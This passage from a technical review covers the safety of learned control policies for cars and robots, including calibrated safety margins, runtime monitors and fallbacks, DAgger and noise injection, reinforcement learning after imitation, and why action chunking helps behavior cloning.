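$$\bar\alpha=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$ runs, $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.061, so the tester uses the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th.

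In the simulated car study, the margin settled at about 0.78 and the pedestrian stayed within it at the guaranteed rate. A rule that recalibrated every time but left out $\kappa$ covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds. A margin of about 0.54, fixed after one calibration, also failed to cover them. In a second study, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 in five rounds. No rule caused a collision in that study, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones having learned to avoid collisions and barely reacting to the new policy.

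The 2026 version uses the same update for model error, with the barrier filter. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the error stayed within the margin in 66.8 percent of runs after a single calibration, 87.2 percent with plain recalibration, and 99.8 percent with the cautious update, against a target of 90 percent. These results confirm the statistical claim, but they don't show that the method prevents collisions, because all three methods avoided every obstacle. A margin that is too small removes the proof of safety but doesn't necessarily cause an accident. On a simulated pendulum, a single calibration was enough, while a controller with no margin failed to stabilize the pendulum.

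Both methods depend on $\kappa$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can calculate a safe value if they know how fast the dynamics and the policy can change, but that value grows exponentially with the length of a run. They suggest estimating the underlying sensitivity from data instead, though this somewhat reduces confidence. The field studies of traffic around automated cars don't provide such an estimate. In the 2025 theory, the pedestrian also follows the same response rule in every round, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who learn over months to exploit a cautious car.

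The proof that the margin converges requires $\kappa$ below one third, but the margin in the drone study settled with $\kappa$ at 0.6. A settled margin resembles the performatively stable model of Perdomo and colleagues, because it is the right margin for the errors that the resulting policy generates.

A safety level of 90 percent is also far below what a car needs. For $\alpha=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula for $\bar\alpha$ requires about 1.5 million runs before each update, whereas the rule of three bounds a fixed policy's failure rate at the same level after about 3,000 runs without a failure. The guarantee applies to each update separately. With $\delta=0.05$, the bounds on the probability of an invalid calibration add up to 1 over 20 updates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 calibrations are valid.

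### Staying where recovery is possible

When nobody can prove a policy safe in advance, a monitor can check it while it runs. One kind of monitor estimates how common the current state and action are in the training data and intervenes when they become too rare. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains why this can be too late. A drone flying towards a tree may be in a state that is common in the training data but irrecoverable, Kang's term for states like this one, where the drone is already too close to turn away.

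A Lyapunov density model takes the future into account. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of the training data at state $s$ and action $a$, and let $f(s,a)$ be the next state. The model starts with $G(s,a)=-\log P(s,a)$, which is large for rare pairs, and then repeats the update

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\;\min_{a'}G(f(s,a),a')\Big\}$$

until $G$ stops changing. The result gives the rarest situation the machine will have to pass through even if it acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the current pair has a density of 0.2, but everything that can follow has a density of 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.1, the simple monitor accepts the pair. The update raises its $G$ from 1.6 to 6.9, above the limit of 2.3, so the controller must choose another action.

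Kang reports that the method performed better than a simple density limit in simulations that included a hopping robot and glucose control. The robot fell over when the cutoff was too loose and stood still when it was too strict. The density model is also learned and can be wrong in unfamiliar states, which weakens its guarantee. A monitor that only checks for rare inputs could also miss a constant camera error like the one in Malili's experiments, because familiar inputs can still be wrong.

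How early an alarm must come depends on what happens after it. Suppose the example car has a constant steering error of one degree, and a fallback controller steers three degrees the other way. The car has 66.8 centimetres of room on each side. While the fallback stops the sideways motion, the car drifts a further third of the distance it has already drifted, so the fallback must take over before the car is 50 centimetres off centre.

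| Delay between alarm and fallback | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 50 cm off centre |
| 0.5 seconds | 22 cm |
| 1 second | 5 cm |
| 1.5 seconds | Too late at any offset |

With a one-second delay, the alarm would have to sound when the car was 5 centimetres off centre. If careful drivers wander up to 10 centimetres off centre, the alarm would sound constantly in normal driving. A detector that recognized every failure by the time the car was 30 centimetres off centre would score very well on recordings but would be too late for that fallback to work.

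Engineers can avoid choosing a fixed threshold by checking each proposed action before the machine carries it out. The learned policy keeps control if the fallback could recover from every state the action might lead to. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The proof only has to cover the fallback, which can be a simple controller with few inputs, so the learned policy can be of any complexity. The fallback still needs working sensors and a safe state it can reach, which depends on the surroundings, since braking to a halt is safer on an empty street than on a motorway.

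Returning control to the policy can also cause problems. If the fallback has stopped the car, the policy resumes with zero speed as its input, and some of Codevilla and colleagues' networks never started moving again from that input.

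## Does training on the states a controller itself reaches make it robust?

A fallback controller limits the damage when a policy reaches unfamiliar states. Engineers can also train the policy on those states. This can work very well in simulation, but someone has to supply the right action, or a reward, for states that ordinary demonstrations don't contain.

### DAgger, step by step

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in 2011. It works as follows:

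1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. This policy runs, and the software saves the states it reaches.
3. For each saved state, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labeled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

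Suppose the first policy lets the example car drift 30 centimetres right of centre. The expert steers back five degrees for each metre off centre, and so labels images from that position with 1.5 degrees to the left. The next policy corrects the drift but may overshoot, in which case the following round collects labels for positions left of centre.

Each round picks the policy that would have done best on all the states collected so far. For a bounded, strongly convex loss, the average loss of these successive policies ends up close to that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be that best policy's average loss over the states of all $N$ rounds, and $\gamma_N$ the remaining gap, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. At least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as their average, so

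$$\min_i\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi_i)]\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

The left side is a policy's loss on its own states, so with unlimited rollouts per round, the recovery bound limits the extra cost to $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant after roughly $uT$ rounds. For $T=300$, $u=5$ and $\varepsilon_N=0.001$, the first term is 1.5, whereas $T^2\varepsilon$ would be 90 at the same error rate.

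But $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than the error on demonstrations, because one policy has to match the expert on the states from every round, including those that bad early policies reached. The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any state and a loss that is convex in the policy's weights, which a neural network's loss is not. With only a few rollouts per round, the basic version needs on the order of $T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For $T=300$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 270,000 rounds.

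In the original DAgger experiments, a person labeled images from the racing game Super Tux Kart with joystick positions, and a linear controller learned to steer around a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which trains on the states the controller itself reaches, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

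### Who labels the states, and which states?

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A controller trained only on the expert's own play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected the expert's labels for the stuck position, and the controller learned to jump free. But early rounds could also fill the data with copies of the same stuck position. Letting the expert choose some of the actions in those rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, probably because Mario then got free and reached more varied places.

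On a real road, early policies would also reach dangerous states. A human expert may label these states badly, because people normally steer by making a small correction and watching its effect, which they can't do when choosing a steering angle for a saved image. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) points out that when the expert's answers are noisy, DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the expert clearly prefers one action in every state. A driver may have no clear preference when the car is already sliding towards a ditch.

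Some variants therefore let a human supervise the policy and take over when something goes wrong. The person is then in control of the car while the corrections are recorded, and can intervene before a crash. But the recording contains corrections only from the takeover onward. If a supervisor always waits until the car is 30 centimetres off centre, the policy may learn to recover from there but still drift that far first.

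*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that refine a driving policy after imitation learning. One of them, TakeAD, turns takeovers into pairs of preferred and rejected behavior. According to the survey, developers mostly use such data once, as a fixed dataset. Developers therefore miss later rounds of DAgger, which would show what the corrected policy gets wrong.

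### Disturbing the expert instead

Noise injection collects examples of recovery without running the learned policy. For example, a motor could add a random offset to a driver's steering while a recorder stores only the angle the driver commanded. The car would drift off course, and the recording would show how the driver brings it back.

The 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues explains why this reaches the right states. A clone's errors enter the machine through its actions, and so does the injected noise. The machine therefore amplifies both in the same directions. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each action, the spread of the displacement $\Delta x_t$ from the undisturbed run is approximately

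$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta x_t)\approx\sigma^2W_t ,$$

where the matrix $W_t$, called the controllability Gramian, adds up the effects at step $t$ of pushes at all earlier steps. Directions in which errors grow most get the widest spread of labels. Directions that noise barely reaches get few labels, but the clone's errors barely grow there either.

In the earlier one-variable machine, the faulty clone looked accurate because the expert's state soon settled near zero. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps the state moving, with a typical displacement of 0.14, and raises the clone's average error from about 0.0003 to about 0.045. Noise also exposes the difference between Simchowitz and colleagues' two look-alike systems. If a push moves $p$ to 0.1 while $q$ is zero, the expert in System 1 responds with $u_p=-0.12$ and the expert in System 2 with $u_p=+0.095$.

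Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the squared distance between the clone's run and the expert's, summed over time, is at most a constant times

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{the clone's squared action error on that mixture}.$$

The error therefore grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. The machine may be unstable without control, but the expert must stabilize it so that runs under the expert converge after a disturbance. The dynamics, the expert and the clone must all be smooth, and smoother systems tolerate larger noise. This result is consistent with Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that every algorithm can fail on unstable machines, because that proof covers only recordings of an undisturbed expert.

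When noise is added to demonstrations, the training label must be the clean command. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Zhang and colleagues used noise that changed each of six action values by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the noisy actions was disastrous, while training on the clean commands improved performance. Some demonstrations should also have no noise, because otherwise the recordings may never include the states where an undisturbed policy spends most of its time. On HalfCheetah, however, the exact share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

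Zhang and colleagues also compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, which shapes the noise according to the learned policy's errors. All three methods had the same number of demonstration runs, which DAgger and DART split into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, a simulated human-like body, simple noise was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to poor rollouts by the learned policies, and DART's to noise that was shaped too aggressively. The experts were networks that could easily label any state, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty human experts have with labeling. DAgger also had only five rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave the added value of repeated interaction to future work.

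In a later experiment, described in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a cart without being given the masses or the pole's length. When they disturbed the state while the expert was balancing the pole, the resulting network stabilized 86 percent of test systems, compared with 5 percent for a network trained on undisturbed runs. They also added this noise to avoid numerical problems when signals near the target become very small, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with recovery.

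Demonstrations can also vary enough without deliberate noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning has limited compounding error, even on an unstable machine, if the expert is smooth and stabilizes the machine and the demonstrations are spread out enough not to concentrate around a thin path. Different drivers or gusty weather might provide some of this spread, but many nearly identical drives would not. Zhang and colleagues require variation only in the directions in which action errors can push the machine.

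Small, rapid noise may not move a car far enough from the centre to show how to recover from a large deviation. With random one-degree errors and a policy that steered back, the example car typically stayed within 6 centimetres of the centre. Showing a recovery from 30 centimetres would take errors about five times as large, or pushes that last longer.

### When does asking again help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated, adaptive questions to the expert, but Spencer and colleagues found that error growth of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable in their hard regime unless the learner can query the expert. The results differ because of how far the clone strays. The noise theorem is useful only if the clone matches the expert closely on the disturbed demonstrations, which keeps it near the states they cover. In the hard regime, the policy class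 can't match the expert, and the clone reaches states the expert never visited. Some of Codevilla and colleagues' cars stopped for no reason. Small disturbances to a moving driver would rarely produce that state, but DAgger would reach it in its first rounds.

Label quality also matters. Zhang and colleagues assume a deterministic expert and recordings of its exact commands. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* proves that learning from recordings alone can be statistically intractable when the expert is noisy, and gives an interactive algorithm that learns by choosing which states to ask the expert about.

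In other settings, querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows this for tasks with finitely many states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and a deterministic expert. Behavior cloning from $N$ demonstrations loses at most about $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$ in expected reward, and no method that queries the expert can improve on this bound in general. The recovery constant suggests why, since advice about what to do after a mistake doesn't help if the mistake has already ruined the rest of the run.

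DAgger can also collect expert labels in the wrong states. Foster and colleagues construct a problem where one exploratory action would help the learner identify the expert's policy. None of the candidate policies takes that action, so DAgger collects no data on its result and does no better than learning from recordings of the expert. A learner that deliberately tries the action needs much less data.

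Combining demonstrations with a few questions can take far less expert effort than relying on questions alone. In a problem from *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), a learner that starts with no demonstrations and asks about one random state per rollout needs at least on the order of $TN_0$ answers to do even modestly well with probability one half, where $N_0$ sets the size of the problem. With the same probability, a learner that starts with about $(N_0/T)\log N_0$ demonstrations can match the expert after three answers. The problem was built to show this advantage, but it suggests that it is sensible in practice to record varied demonstrations first and then ask about the failures that remain.

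### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning needs no expert labels, because a reward tells the policy how well its actions turned out. Training usually starts from a policy that already imitates human driving. This policy drives in a simulator, a scoring rule rates each run $\tau$ with a reward $R(\tau)$, and an update makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. Yang and colleagues write the objective in a form equivalent to maximizing

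$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\,\Omega(\pi),$$

where $p_\pi$ is the distribution of runs under the current policy and $\Omega$ penalizes moving too far from a reference, often the imitation policy. Since the runs come from $p_\pi$, a policy that drifts also gets practice in drifted states, and earns more if it recovers.

Many recent methods use group-relative updates, which sample several behaviors from the same situation and compare their rewards. If three paths score 0.9 and a fourth hits a parked car and scores 0, the average is 0.675. Dividing each path's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives the good paths a weight of +0.58 and the bad one −1.73. If all four score 0.9, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues note that such equal scores are common in routine traffic. A policy that stays close to its demonstrations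 may also never try the maneuver that would earn a higher reward.

Not all reinforcement learning for driving is closed-loop. One common reward is the NAVSIM score, which rates a single plan made from a recorded frame. A method that uses it this way maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)],$$

where $a$ is a whole plan and $r$ its score. The policy chooses its own plans but always starts from the human driver's states, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its previous plan. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) separates closed-loop learning from other training on rewards and preferences for this reason, though it notes that the methods often overlap. Its own second training stage teaches a planner to keep away from specific bad paths in each scene. That teaches avoidance, but recovery also requires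 practice after a mistake.

The results that Yang and colleagues collected are consistent with this distinction but don't prove it. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score they list, 94.9, but its driving score on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive is only 65.0. CRAFT, which learns from its own rollouts, did best of the four planners with Bench2Drive results that use no foundation model (a large network pretrained on general data). It had a driving score of 75.8 and completed 56 percent of routes without infractions. DriveDPO, which learns from comparisons between safe and unsafe paths, scored 62.0 and completed 31 percent without infractions. These planners differ in much more than their training after imitation, so the gap in their scores isn't a measure of the effect of closed-loop practice.

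### Training on constructed emergencies

Rewards and expert labels both help only if training includes the situations where a policy fails. Near-collisions are too rare and dangerous to collect on purpose, so researchers construct them from recorded drives. According to *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the SimScale method shifts the car's path in a reconstructed scene and uses a program to supply the correction. World Engine instead searches recordings for situations where the policy is likely to fail and rebuilds them for training, which Theocharous and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning.

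*CriticalScenes*, by Theocharous and colleagues, uses supervised learning instead. Of 1,060 attempts to build a collision course in 53 reconstructed street scenes, 188 produced usable scenarios, each paired with a path that avoids the crash. They trained two planners on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary recorded scenes. For SparseDrive, which chooses among 18 typical paths, they also added nine paths based on the evasive manoeuvres. The table gives NeuroNCAP collision rates in percent, from 2,000 closed-loop runs of each version.

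| Version | Head-on | Stationary vehicle | From the side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, added paths only | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.0 |
| SparseDrive, added paths and training | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after training | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

The added paths made SparseDrive slightly worse until it had learned when to use them, so the improvement must have come from the training. Comparison with a version trained further on ordinary scenes alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from the emergencies. Theocharous and colleagues also kept the version from the second of five passes through the data because it did best in closed loop, apparently on this same benchmark. That choice may make the result look slightly better than it is, but it is unlikely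 to explain a drop of 24 percentage points. The training may also have made SparseDrive worse at ordinary driving, where its displacement error at 3 seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

UniAD's displacement error at 3 seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres on 20 held-out emergencies, but its collision rate barely changed. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that this may be because UniAD lacked SparseDrive's ready-made evasive paths, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the corrections were fixed in advance, so UniAD's own swerves may have taken it to positions they did not cover. Running the trained planner and adding corrections for those positions, as DAgger would, could test this.

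### Does the policy learn the simulator?

Critics object that a policy trained in a simulator may learn the simulator's quirks instead of how to drive. If simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, the policy earns rewards for forcing its way into gaps that a real driver might close. The scoring rule can cause similar problems. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits one easy component, even if its overall driving doesn't improve.

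Learned simulators add a further risk. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes closed-loop training of a driving model inside a learned world model. The driving model proposes a path, a simple model of the car computes its next position, and the world model returns the next state and a reward. If such a world model shares the optimism bias found in world models for robots, reinforcement learning will favor actions that earn rewards in the simulator but would fail in reality.

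Gao and colleagues found that policies do better on the benchmark their developers used, which gives some support to the objection. The CriticalScenes result is evidence against it. Theocharous and colleagues rendered their training images with a different reconstruction method from NeuroNCAP's, so SparseDrive can't have improved just by learning the visual flaws of the training images. It also detected the dangerous vehicle only slightly more often after training (96.7 percent, up from 93.5), which suggests that most of the improvement was in planning. But the training and test scenes both come from the nuScenes recordings, and both put a vehicle on a collision course, so the test gives little evidence about other roads or dangers.

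Tests on real vehicles would be more convincing. Yang and colleagues list a few refined policies that developers have driven on real roads or tested on real vehicles, including HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2. The tests used different vehicles, sensors, situations and measures. These tests show that such policies can run on a real car, but not how much closed-loop training improved them.

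## Why can acting on older observations work better than constant feedback?

Many robot policies perform better when they use new observations less often, even though feedback lets a controller correct its errors. In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several or all of them before taking another. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared this with taking a new observation before every action on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that executed chunks succeeded 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for policies that took a new observation before every action. The simulator pauses while the network computes, so slow computation doesn't explain the difference.

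*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that success usually peaks at an intermediate number of actions per observation, and that long stretches without a new observation are largely specific to imitation learning. Reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which solves a new planning problem at each step, get their best results by replanning as fast as possible. The puzzle therefore concerns only feedback learned from demonstrations.

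### Letting the machine settle

Feedback does harm when a policy's reaction to a displacement makes the displacement larger. On a stable system constructed by Simchowitz and colleagues, every learned policy that observed the state before each action produced larger errors than doing nothing. In a 2025 analysis of a synthetic stable system, Zhang and colleagues found that errors grew exponentially with frequent feedback and that executing actions in chunks curbed this growth.

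An invented machine shows how. Let it follow $x'=0.9x+u$, so that a deviation left alone shrinks by 10 percent a step. The clone has learned the harmful response $u=0.3x$, because its demonstrations never showed how to respond to a displacement. Its plans would suit a different machine, $x'=0.5x+u$, on which deviations would shrink by 20 percent a step. From a deviation $x$ it therefore plans the actions $0.3x$, $0.24x$, $0.192x$ and so on. If the clone executes $\ell$ of these before looking again, each chunk multiplies the deviation by

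$$4(0.9)^{\ell}-3(0.8)^{\ell}.$$

| Actions per observation | Deviation after 60 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56,000 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.09 |

Every row uses the same policy. Within a chunk, the growing deviation can't influence the actions, and the planned actions fade, so the machine's own stability has time to reduce the deviation. Here, deviations don't shrink overall until the policy takes 11 actions per observation.

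Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the machine is incrementally stable without feedback, with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and each plan would stabilize some machine, though not necessarily the real one. If the policy's reaction to a change in state has slope at most $L$, the whole loop is stable once the number of executed actions exceeds

$$\frac{\log(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } C)}{\log(1/\rho)} .$$

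The squared distance from the expert's run, summed over time, is then at most a constant times the clone's squared error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. The required chunks stay fairly short because their length grows only logarithmically with the polynomial. With $\rho=0.9$, doubling the polynomial adds fewer than seven steps. The policy must execute these chunks as well as predict them, because a policy that executes only the first action of each plan falls under the first row of the table. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while the length of the predicted chunk mattered much less.

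A robot arm can get the stability it needs from its low-level controller. Suppose each action is a target position, and a fast controller moves the arm 30 percent of the remaining distance at each step. Two arms that start 10 centimetres apart but receive the same targets will be 2.8 millimetres apart after ten steps, even if the learned policy makes no corrections. The controller does not correct errors in the targets themselves, so if they are always off by a centimetre, the arm will end up a centimetre off too.

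This stabilizes only the arm, so a cup that the gripper has knocked over stays down. If an action means "move 2 centimetres left" instead of "go to this point", a displacement also persists until something corrects it. Chunks are dangerous on a machine that is unstable without feedback. With $x'=1.2x+u$, for example, ten steps without a new observation multiply an uncorrected deviation by about six.

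### New actions from old images

Lazzati and colleagues argue that the robot doesn't need to execute chunks. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, the best delayed policy succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, more often than the chunked policy. A delayed policy chooses each action separately and makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, so neither the smoothness of actions planned together nor having fewer decisions can explain the benefit.

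Part of the benefit comes from how people demonstrate. On held-out Libero-90 demonstrations, the operator's action was easiest to predict from an observation 10 steps old, which is half a second at the recordings' 20 steps per second. An older observation couldn't be more informative than the current one if operators responded only to what was in front of them.

Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. The operator reaches the handle, pauses for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. If the pause lasts ten steps, the images hardly change during it, so a policy that sees only the current image learns to pull with a probability of about one in eleven at each step. A quarter of the time, it pulls within three steps. A delayed policy sees the image from ten steps earlier, which shows whether the arm was still approaching, so it can determine when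 the pause is over.

Better prediction from older observations can't fully explain chunking's advantage. Across the 90 tasks, that advantage had little correlation with how much a delay improved prediction. On several tasks, a single-step policy predicted the demonstrations about as well as a delayed one but succeeded much less often.

Older observations also carry less of the policy's accumulated error. Lazzati and colleagues assume that a displacement $d$ persists without growing by itself, that an action error displaces the machine by at most its own size, and that the policy's action changes by at most $d$ in response. A single-step policy can then double the displacement at every step. In a chunk of $k$ actions, all based on the observation at the start, each action adds at most $d$, so the displacement at the end is at most $(k+1)d$. Over a horizon $T$, an initial error can grow by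 these factors:

$$2^{T}\ \text{for a single-step policy},\qquad (k+1)^{T/k}\ \text{for chunks of } k .$$

For 20 steps and $k=10$, the factors are about a million and 121. Lazzati and colleagues prove that growth of each order occurs in some tasks. The upper bound for chunks also holds for delayed policies if the predictions stay accurate over the whole chunk. If actions are target positions that the arm reaches almost at once, the worst-case cost grows only with $T^2$ for single-step policies and with $T^2/k$ for chunked and delayed policies.

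This theory assumes less about the machine than Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which requires displacements to fade rather than just persist. Its guarantee is also weaker, because errors can still grow exponentially when $k$ is fixed. The two results are compatible. In the invented example above, a policy that always uses the action it planned ten steps earlier also stabilizes the machine, with deviations eventually shrinking by about 5 percent a step.

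### Many predictors in one network

Delays worked less well on Robomimic, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length and delay for each row. This choice probably makes both methods look slightly better relative to single-step policies, which have no such setting.

| Tasks | Single-step | Chunked | Fixed delay | Random delay |
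|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to implicit ensembling. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from each earlier one back to the start of the chunk. In effect, it contains many predictors whose mistakes partly differ, but a policy with a fixed delay uses only one of them. In the last column, the robot draws a new random delay at every step. This uses all the predictors without executing a chunk, and it performs nearly as well as chunking or better.

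One result fits poorly with the ensemble explanation of chunking. Averaging the predictions should show the benefit of an ensemble most directly, and it did lower the prediction error on Robomimic, but the averaged policy's success rate on Tool Hang was only 42.2 percent. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness matters but don't show why. Combining several separately trained networks did help, raising success to 87.6 percent on Tool Hang and 41.5 percent on Transport. This supports using ensembles, but it doesn't prove that chunking works because it acts as one.

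The same comparison was repeated on a real arm, with 50 runs per method on each of three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread from a toaster and putting sushi in a cup. Single-step policies did poorly, a fixed delay of five steps did better but generally fell short of chunking, and random delays matched or exceeded chunking. The ordering is the same as in simulation, but 50 runs per task are too few to distinguish methods that perform similarly.

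All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but performance improved when the policy treated each group of five actions as a single action. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people revise their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so neighbouring actions in a fast recording belong to one decision and the policy needs to treat them as a unit.

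### Does more data rescue single-step policies?

Park and Levine tested whether single-step policies fail because they have too few demonstrations. They generated an unlimited supply of scripted demonstrations with OCBench, a benchmark of 28 simulated manipulation tasks that runs at up to 200,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. On two tasks, single-step policies failed almost completely even though training never reused a demonstration. Policies that executed 25 actions at a time did well on the same tasks, so a shortage of data can't be the cause.

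On one of these tasks, a policy with a random delay of up to nine steps did well, but not as well as one with chunking. This agrees with what Lazzati and colleagues found at high frequencies, since OCBench runs at 50 steps a second.

Park and Levine also removed the scripts' memory by making them choose a new plan at every step. This narrowed the gap between single-step and chunked policies but didn't close it, so memory in the demonstrations explains only part of chunking's advantage on that task. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' proof that chunks can help even when the expert responds only to the current state.

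If missing memory is part of the problem, giving the policy more history could be an alternative to chunking, but the evidence conflicts. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* varied how much history the policy received. According to Goyal's (2026) summary in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, it found that chunking's advantage shrinks when the policy sees more history. Park and Levine's policies, however, could get worse with added history, possibly because it let them copy their own past actions.

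### What happens to one wrong action

Goyal measured directly whether errors fade. On twelve simulated tasks, he added a small error to one action, about as large as the trained policy's typical error, and let the run continue in two ways. Either the robot carried out the remaining actions unchanged, or the policy replanned at every step. In each case Goyal compared the run with an undisturbed one, using the same random numbers for the policy in both, and fitted

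$$\log\|\text{distance after } j \text{ steps}\|\approx\alpha+\lambda j .$$

A positive $\lambda$ means that the error grows. Without replanning, the median $\lambda$ over 24 steps was between 0.006 and 0.026 for every task, which corresponds to growth of 15 to 87 percent over those steps. Errors clearly grew in 3 to 31 percent of states and clearly shrank in at most 5.5 percent. In the rest, the direction was unclear.

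Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing, but hardly ever made it clearly shrink. Goyal suggests that policies trained only on demonstrations don't learn to recover from errors, and that engineers should train recovery explicitly.

The results depend heavily on the length of the measurement period. Over the first 8 steps, errors clearly grew in 40 to 85 percent of states, because they typically grew fast at first and then levelled off. Part of the difference between the 8-step and 24-step results may come from the threshold for clear growth. Goyal describes this threshold as a doubling over the period measured, but the printed distributions fit a fixed rate of about 0.043 per step for both periods, which means growth of 41 percent over 8 steps and 183 percent over 24.

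An error that levels off is closer to Lazzati and colleagues' assumption that displacements persist than to Zhang and colleagues' assumption that they fade. It doesn't refute the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for chunking to work. Goyal also measured only what happens to a single error. He didn't test whether errors from successive plans add up, or whether the robot completed its task.

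### Where the accounts agree

All these studies are consistent with one explanation. Demonstrations contain little information about how to respond to a displacement, so a cloned policy's feedback is unreliable when it needs to correct one. More demonstrations of the same narrow kind don't fix this. Acting on older observations, through either action chunks or delays, weakens the faulty feedback.

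Studies disagree about what action chunks contribute besides delay. Lazzati and colleagues find that delays, made random if necessary, reproduce nearly all of the benefit at moderate speeds, but Park and Levine still find an advantage for chunks at 50 steps a second. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the machine's own stability. Running delayed and chunked policies on the same arm, first with target positions as actions and then with relative movements, would help settle this.

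### The price of not looking

If the example car executed one second of steering from each image, it would travel almost 9 metres before using a new one. A cyclist who appeared just after an image was taken would not affect the steering until then. A policy with a half-second delay receives every image, but the car travels about 4.5 metres before responding to each one.

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, analyse when this price is worth paying. They compare two policies that see equally long histories, one of which executes $d$ more actions per observation. At the last of these actions, the longer chunk has the disadvantage of missing $d$ recent states. Its advantage is that it started from older information, such as which of two routes the demonstrator had chosen, and has stuck to the plan since. Let $\Delta$ be the extra imitation loss of the longer chunk. If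 the policy's implicit model of the world is accurate and every step is equally predictable, their result becomes

$$\alpha_f-\epsilon_b\left(1-P_b^{2d}\right)\le\Delta\le\epsilon_f\left(1-P_f^{2d}\right)-\alpha_b .$$

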